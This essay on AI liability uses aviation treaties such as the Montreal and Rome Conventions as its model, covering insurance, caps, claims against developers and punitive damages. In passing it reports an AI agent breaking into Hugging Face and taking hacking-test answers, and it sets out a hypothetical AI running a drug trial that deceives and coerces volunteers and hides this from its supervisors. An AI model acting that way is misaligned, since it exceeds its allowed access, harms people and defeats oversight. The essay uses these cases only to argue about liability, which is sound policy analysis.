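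The lawyer preferred something like no-fault car insurance, held mainly by the business that uses the AI, with a fault-based system on top for extremely high damages. This is close to Montreal's two tiers, although the lawyer offered it as an alternative to aviation law. Trout's scheme and the model bill apply only to catastrophes, so they would not compensate the person with the broken leg. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues in its summary of the bill that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few companies have access to the evidence about a model's design and training. That is a good reason to move the burden of proof, but presumed fault would also do that for large claims.

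### An illustration: a medical adviser

The following rule is an illustration, not anyone's proposal. It uses Tran's example of a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model. Tran thinks that the company's liability for inaccurate advice might be fairly clear, but that the foreign developer's liability is still unsettled.

Under a Montreal-style rule, the deployer would take the carrier's place and owe compensation if the chatbot's advice contradicted a recognised standard, such as the approved dose of a medicine, and a patient was physically injured by following it. This test would serve the same purpose as "accident" in Article 17, because it describes an event and not how careful the company was. The first tier would be $200,000 per patient, with no cap on the total, and the deployer would have to carry insurance.

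Suppose the chatbot tells two patients to take ten times the right dose. One spends a week in hospital and loses $80,000. The deployer pays all of it, even if it tested the system thoroughly. If that patient was a quarter to blame, for example for ignoring a clear warning on the packet, the payment falls to $60,000. The other patient suffers permanent kidney damage and loses $1.2 million. The deployer owes the first $200,000 in any event, and the remaining $1 million unless it proves one of the defences available to an airline.

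If the error came from a flaw in the American model that no reasonable test would have found, the deployer could prove that it had taken care, and the second patient would have to sue a foreign developer for the $1 million. An AI pilot would create the same gap in the Montreal Convention. The rule could narrow this gap by treating the developer as the deployer's agent. The deployer would then have to prove that the developer had taken care too, and it may not have the evidence.

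After paying, the deployer or its insurer would seek recourse from the developer. If both companies had been careless and a court put 70 per cent of the blame on the developer, the deployer could recover $56,000 of the first patient's $80,000 and $840,000 of the second patient's $1.2 million. But Montreal only preserves whatever right of recourse already exists, and a contract can remove it. The Future of Life Institute complains that AI developers use contracts to push liability onto smaller companies, which have little ability to test or fix the underlying model. Article 26 of Montreal protects passengers from such terms, but it doesn't protect the airline from its own suppliers' terms. Unless the rule for AI also voided a developer's disclaimers against deployers, the deployer could bear the whole $1.28 million.

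## Where does the comparison between airlines and AI fail?

### Victims who are not customers

Many victims of AI will not have chosen to use it, unlike airline passengers, who choose their flights, or the patients in the medical example, who chose to use the chatbot. In July 2026 it emerged that an AI agent run by OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Porcaro (2026) recounts in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* that OpenAI did not realise for nearly a week that it was responsible, and that it later disclosed breaches of several other services. The agent reportedly took answers to a test of hacking skills, which was a fairly harmless loss. If it had taken medical records instead, a rule that protected only customers, as Montreal does, would have given the patients no compensation.

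Aviation has separate treaties for third parties, but few states have joined them. The Rome Convention of 1952 makes the operator of a foreign aircraft strictly liable for damage on the ground, up to a cap per accident that depends on the aircraft's weight. According to the preamble to the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties* (1952), liability was limited so as "not to hinder the development of international civil air transport", which was also the argument for Warsaw's cap. A 1978 protocol raised the limits, to about 26.6 million SDR per accident for a 400-tonne airliner and 125,000 SDR for each person killed or injured.

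An aircraft's weight is a poor guide to the damage it can cause. In April 2002 a plane of about 1.3 tonnes flew into the Pirelli skyscraper in Milan. The crash killed three people, including the pilot, injured more than 150 and caused over €50 million in damage, according to the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law's *Air Transportation (Third-Party Liability)*. The 1978 cap for a plane of that weight, 300,000 SDR, would have covered less than 1 per cent of the loss. A cap for AI based on the size of the model could fall short in the same way.

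ICAO tried again in 2009 with two treaties. The General Risks Convention applies Montreal's two tiers to ordinary accidents if an aircraft in flight caused the damage. ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of or Accession to the General Risks Convention* lists death, bodily injury, mental injury and property damage as covered losses. The Unlawful Interference Convention covers terrorism and hijacking. It makes the operator strictly liable up to a cap, above which victims would claim from an international fund financed by the industry.

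| Treaty | Who can claim | Owed without fault | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention, 1999 | Passengers and shippers | 151,880 SDR per passenger for death or injury | 145 |
| Rome Convention, 1952 | People on the ground | Up to a cap per accident, by weight | 51 |
| General Risks Convention, 2009 | Third parties | 750,000 to 700 million SDR per event, by weight | 12 (not in force) |
| Unlawful Interference Convention, 2009 | Third parties | Up to 700 million SDR per event, by weight, then the fund | 10 (not in force) |

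Both of the 2009 treaties need 35 parties to enter into force. According to ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage to Third Parties*, the treaty on terrorism also needs its parties to have a combined 750 million departing passengers a year. Nine of its ten parties have together declared about 13 million.

Governments had several reasons to stay out of the treaties on ground damage. Such damage usually falls under the law of the country where it happens, whereas a passenger's claim might fall under any of half a dozen national laws. Most delegations in 2009 saw no need for a new treaty on ordinary accidents, since insurance was available at reasonable rates. National laws also differed sharply. The United Kingdom and Switzerland signed the Rome Convention but never ratified it. Neither limited liability for ground damage, so joining could have left their own residents worse off. Canada,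 Australia and Nigeria joined and later left, according to the list of parties to the *Convention on Damage Caused by Foreign Aircraft to Third Parties*. Critics of the terrorism treaty objected that it made airlines pay for attacks in which they were also victims.

This is a weak reason not to protect third parties from AI, because the General Risks Convention provides a model and countries such as Germany already impose strict liability for ground damage under national law. It is a better reason to doubt that there will be a treaty. A victim of a foreign AI system may well be able to sue at home, and will then need a treaty mainly to collect the damages awarded.

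### Harm without an accident

A plane crash happens at one time and place, and nobody doubts that it injured the people on board. In November 2025 seven families sued AI developers, alleging that chatbots had induced psychosis and encouraged suicide, according to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026). Under a test like Article 17's, the families would have to identify an unexpected or unusual event. That could be hard, because months of conversation may do serious harm even if no single message is unusual.

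AI can also cause harm that is not physical. A false AI summary can ruin a business without injuring anyone, and the Montreal Convention would not cover that loss. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected its argument that users could check the answers themselves. The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), describes harm that no liability rule can reach. In his example, no court would make Meta pay if it released a model openly, Chinese laboratories learned from it, and OpenAI hurried to stay ahead and released something dangerous.

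A law can avoid many of these problems by covering only listed harms, as Montreal does. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025), a report on American liability and insurance, recommends strict liability for a subset of AI harms. The model bill in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) applies when AI causes at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The harm can come from a single event or accumulate over any 12 months, so slower harms can qualify.

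Copying Article 29 as well would be dangerous. If the listed claims were the only ones allowed, a business harmed by a false summary would lose whatever remedy it now has. The bill leaves negligence, product liability and other existing claims in place. Developers would get less certainty than airlines do, but that seems acceptable while nobody knows what a complete list would contain.

### Finding the carrier

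An airline passenger can read the carrier's name on the ticket, but someone harmed by AI may struggle to identify who is responsible. One company may train a model, another modify it and a third offer it to the public, and anyone can download an openly released model. Insurance Europe, the European insurers' trade body, points out that motor insurance relies on vehicle registers and that no similar source exists for identifying AI operators. American liability law is unsettled even when the companies involved are known. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds gaps in liability for AI agents, especially for the developers of the underlying models.

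The usual answer is to channel claims to the deployer and let it seek recourse, as in the medical example. This works well when the deployer is a hospital or a bank, because the victim can identify it, it chose how to use the system, and a regulator can check its insurance. It works badly when the deployer is a start-up with no assets or an anonymous criminal running a downloaded model.

The Future of Life Institute's bill instead exempts deployers and makes every frontier developer in the chain liable for the whole loss. The developers then divide the loss among themselves according to how much each contributed to it. A developer that releases a model openly remains strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. The bill also voids contracts that require others to cover a frontier developer's liability, whereas Montreal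 leaves airlines and their suppliers free to make such contracts.

A law could make deployers liable for ordinary injuries and developers liable for catastrophes, provided that it clearly defined the boundary between them. A clinic can check the doses its chatbot recommends and insure against errors, but it could never pay for an epidemic. The bill's threshold may go out of date, as the airline liability limit fixed in francs did. The bill covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and dangerous models will need fewer as training becomes more efficient.

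### One flaw, ten million claims

If a crash kills all 300 people on board, the carrier owes at most about 45.6 million SDR in the first tier. Even if every family proves a loss of 1,000,000 SDR and the carrier cannot avoid liability above that tier, it owes 300 million SDR in total. If a flaw in a popular AI service cost 10 million users 1,000 SDR each, and the first tier covered financial loss, the company would owe 10 billion SDR (about $13 billion) even if it had been careful.

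Some aviation losses are much larger, though. Shan's *Aviation Insurance under the Modernization of Rome Convention 1952* cites an estimate of $40 billion for the attacks of 11 September 2001, mostly from damage on the ground. Private insurers had covered ordinary crashes for decades, but after a loss of this size they withdrew cover from the airlines, and governments had to provide war-risk insurance so that flights could resume. The United States also retroactively limited liability for the attacks to the insurance already in place.

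Insurers are pulling back from AI before any such loss has occurred. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an April 2026 report that American state regulators had approved more than 80 per cent of insurers' requests to exclude AI from corporate policies. Most current policies still appear to cover AI, so the exclusions would affect businesses when they renew. Some insurers now sell AI cover, but limit it to between $25 million and $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of cover. Insurance depends on most customers not claiming at the same time, and CSIS sees a particular danger in the small number of underlying models because one failure could produce thousands of claims at once.

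Insurance Europe argues that compulsory insurance works only for similar risks, and only with good data, competition, willing insurers and enough reinsurance (insurance for insurers). It thinks AI meets none of these conditions, and that compulsion could raise premiums and make companies less careful. It has an interest in keeping its members free to refuse business, and Massachusetts made car insurance compulsory in 1927, before motoring was a mature market. But its point about similar risks is a good one, since a medical chatbot and a share-trading program pose very different risks. That favours compulsory cover for particular uses, as *Insuring emerging risks* recommends, over one rule for all AI.

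Some advocates of compulsory cover also expect insurers to make AI safer. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, prefers insurers to auditors chosen by the developer because insurers would risk their own capital. Experience with cyber insurance is less encouraging. In an article republished by LawAI, a legal research institute, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that liability insurers are unlikely to model AI risks accurately or persuade clients to reduce them.

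The evidence from cyber insurance is mixed. CSIS says that the market took about 20 years to mature and that insurers never learned to verify clients' security well enough to discipline them, but also that underwriters' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' worries with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. Both accounts can be right, because an insurer that can't verify a client's overall security can still ask whether the client uses multi-factor authentication and get a yes-or-no answer. Nobody has an equally simple question that would reveal whether an AI agent is safe.

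Customers may also end up paying for the insurance. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, argues that strict liability could leave the people it protects worse off if the extra cost of insuring against injury exceeds the gain in safety. This worry applies most clearly to customers, because a stranger whose data an AI agent steals has not paid for the service.

A cap on liability per event would make the first tier easier to insure. But a cap of 700 million SDR, the highest figure in the General Risks Convention, would give each of the 10 million users only 70 SDR regardless of fault. Private insurance, with public backing for losses above its limit, would work better. This is roughly how governments got airlines flying again in 2001. CSIS proposes that Congress prepare a federal backstop for catastrophic AI losses that private insurers cannot absorb. AI Frontiers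 suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens.

Weil objects to the American nuclear model, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the industry's liability and leaves the public with losses beyond the cap. Weil argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe but nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes. Governments could partly meet this objection by charging developers for government backing, with higher charges for riskier models, but they would still have to work out which models are riskier.

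### Paying for harm or preventing it

The Montreal Convention aims to compensate victims, and it bars punitive damages. Barring them would be a serious weakness in a law meant to prevent AI catastrophes, because a company that could never pay for a disaster has too little financial reason to avoid one. In *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, Weil (2026) calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks. Weil's 2024 essay argues that punitive damages could help if courts awarded them after near misses, when a system did limited harm in a way that suggested it could easily have done far more.

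Weil imagines an AI system running a trial of a risky drug. It struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion. Split among the hundred participants, this would give each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

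American law would have to change first. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and courts dislike awards that are a large multiple of the actual loss, whereas this one would be 200 times the loss. Estimating the risk is a harder problem. If the court put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02 per cent instead of 0.2 per cent, the punitive award would fall to $200 million, and experts could easily disagree by more than a factor of ten. Weil replies that every safety policy depends on such an estimate, at least implicitly, and that a jury has the advantage of seeing how the system failed. This is true, but a jury has to name a sum, while a regulator can require a sensible precaution without choosing between the two figures. Weil also accepts that the method fails if near misses are rare, or if the measures that prevent small harms do little to prevent large ones.

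The Future of Life Institute's bill would not apply to the drug trial, because 100 injuries and $10 million in losses fall far below its thresholds. Its strict liability begins only after a catastrophe, when the developer may be unable to pay. The institute's summary mentions civil penalties but not compulsory insurance. Weil's proposal would apply earlier, and he also favours insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. Together, these measures deal with the risk of bankruptcy better than the bill does, if insurers will sell the cover.

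Aviation became safe with much less help from liability than either proposal assumes. By Grigorieff's figures, the fatal accident rate fell more than a thousandfold between the late 1920s and 1999, and for most of that time the Warsaw Convention capped airlines' liability on international flights. Regulators approved aircraft designs and licensed pilots, and investigators published their findings on the causes of accidents. Airlines also had strong commercial reasons to avoid crashes. Liability may still have contributed, since manufacturers could face claims outside the treaty and domestic passengers' claims often weren't capped.

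An airline cannot carry passengers without a regulator's approval, so it is hard to believe CSIS's claim that insurers' conditions do more than any statute to keep aviation disciplined day to day. CSIS's own first recommendation is a database of AI incidents modelled on aviation's safety reporting system, which collects information about problems before they cause deaths.

Weil answers that certification works only when regulators know what to require, and that for advanced AI they don't. Early aviation regulators didn't know either, and learned from a long series of crashes, each terrible but limited in scale. If the first major AI failure could be a catastrophe, governments need to learn from smaller failures. Liability can make this harder, because a company that expects a lawsuit has a reason not to disclose its failures.

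### Who would sign a treaty?

Many of the governments that negotiated the Warsaw Convention had both airlines and passengers to protect. With AI, most governments would have victims to protect but no leading developers, because these are concentrated in a few countries, mainly the United States and China. A treaty that made developers pay foreign victims would cost those two countries the most.

Neither the United States nor China seems eager for an AI liability treaty. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather keep AI safe through lawsuits than through new rules, though experts doubt that American law covers rogue agents. CSIS reports that China is using insurance policy to speed up AI adoption. Weil thinks a treaty to enforce foreign courts' judgments, particularly between the United States and China, would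 help a great deal but may not be feasible. The General Risks Convention has a clause on enforcing foreign judgments, but ICAO's *Convention on Compensation for Damage Caused by Aircraft to Third Parties* lists only 12 parties, which include Kuwait, Ghana and Montenegro but none of the large aviation powers.

Other governments do have leverage through access to their markets. The United States used it in 1965, when it threatened to leave the Warsaw Convention. Insurance can also provide leverage. Most large oil ports admit only tankers with liability insurance, and in 2012 the United States and its European allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian crude by denying them cover. The European Union could likewise require foreign developers to carry insurance and accept the jurisdiction of European courts before selling their models there.

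This would work against a company that wants European customers, but it would do little about a model that anyone can download, and developers might prefer to leave a small country. Developers' home governments also have leverage. The Trump administration has used export controls to restrict Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, so the US government could deny the best systems to a country that demanded too much.
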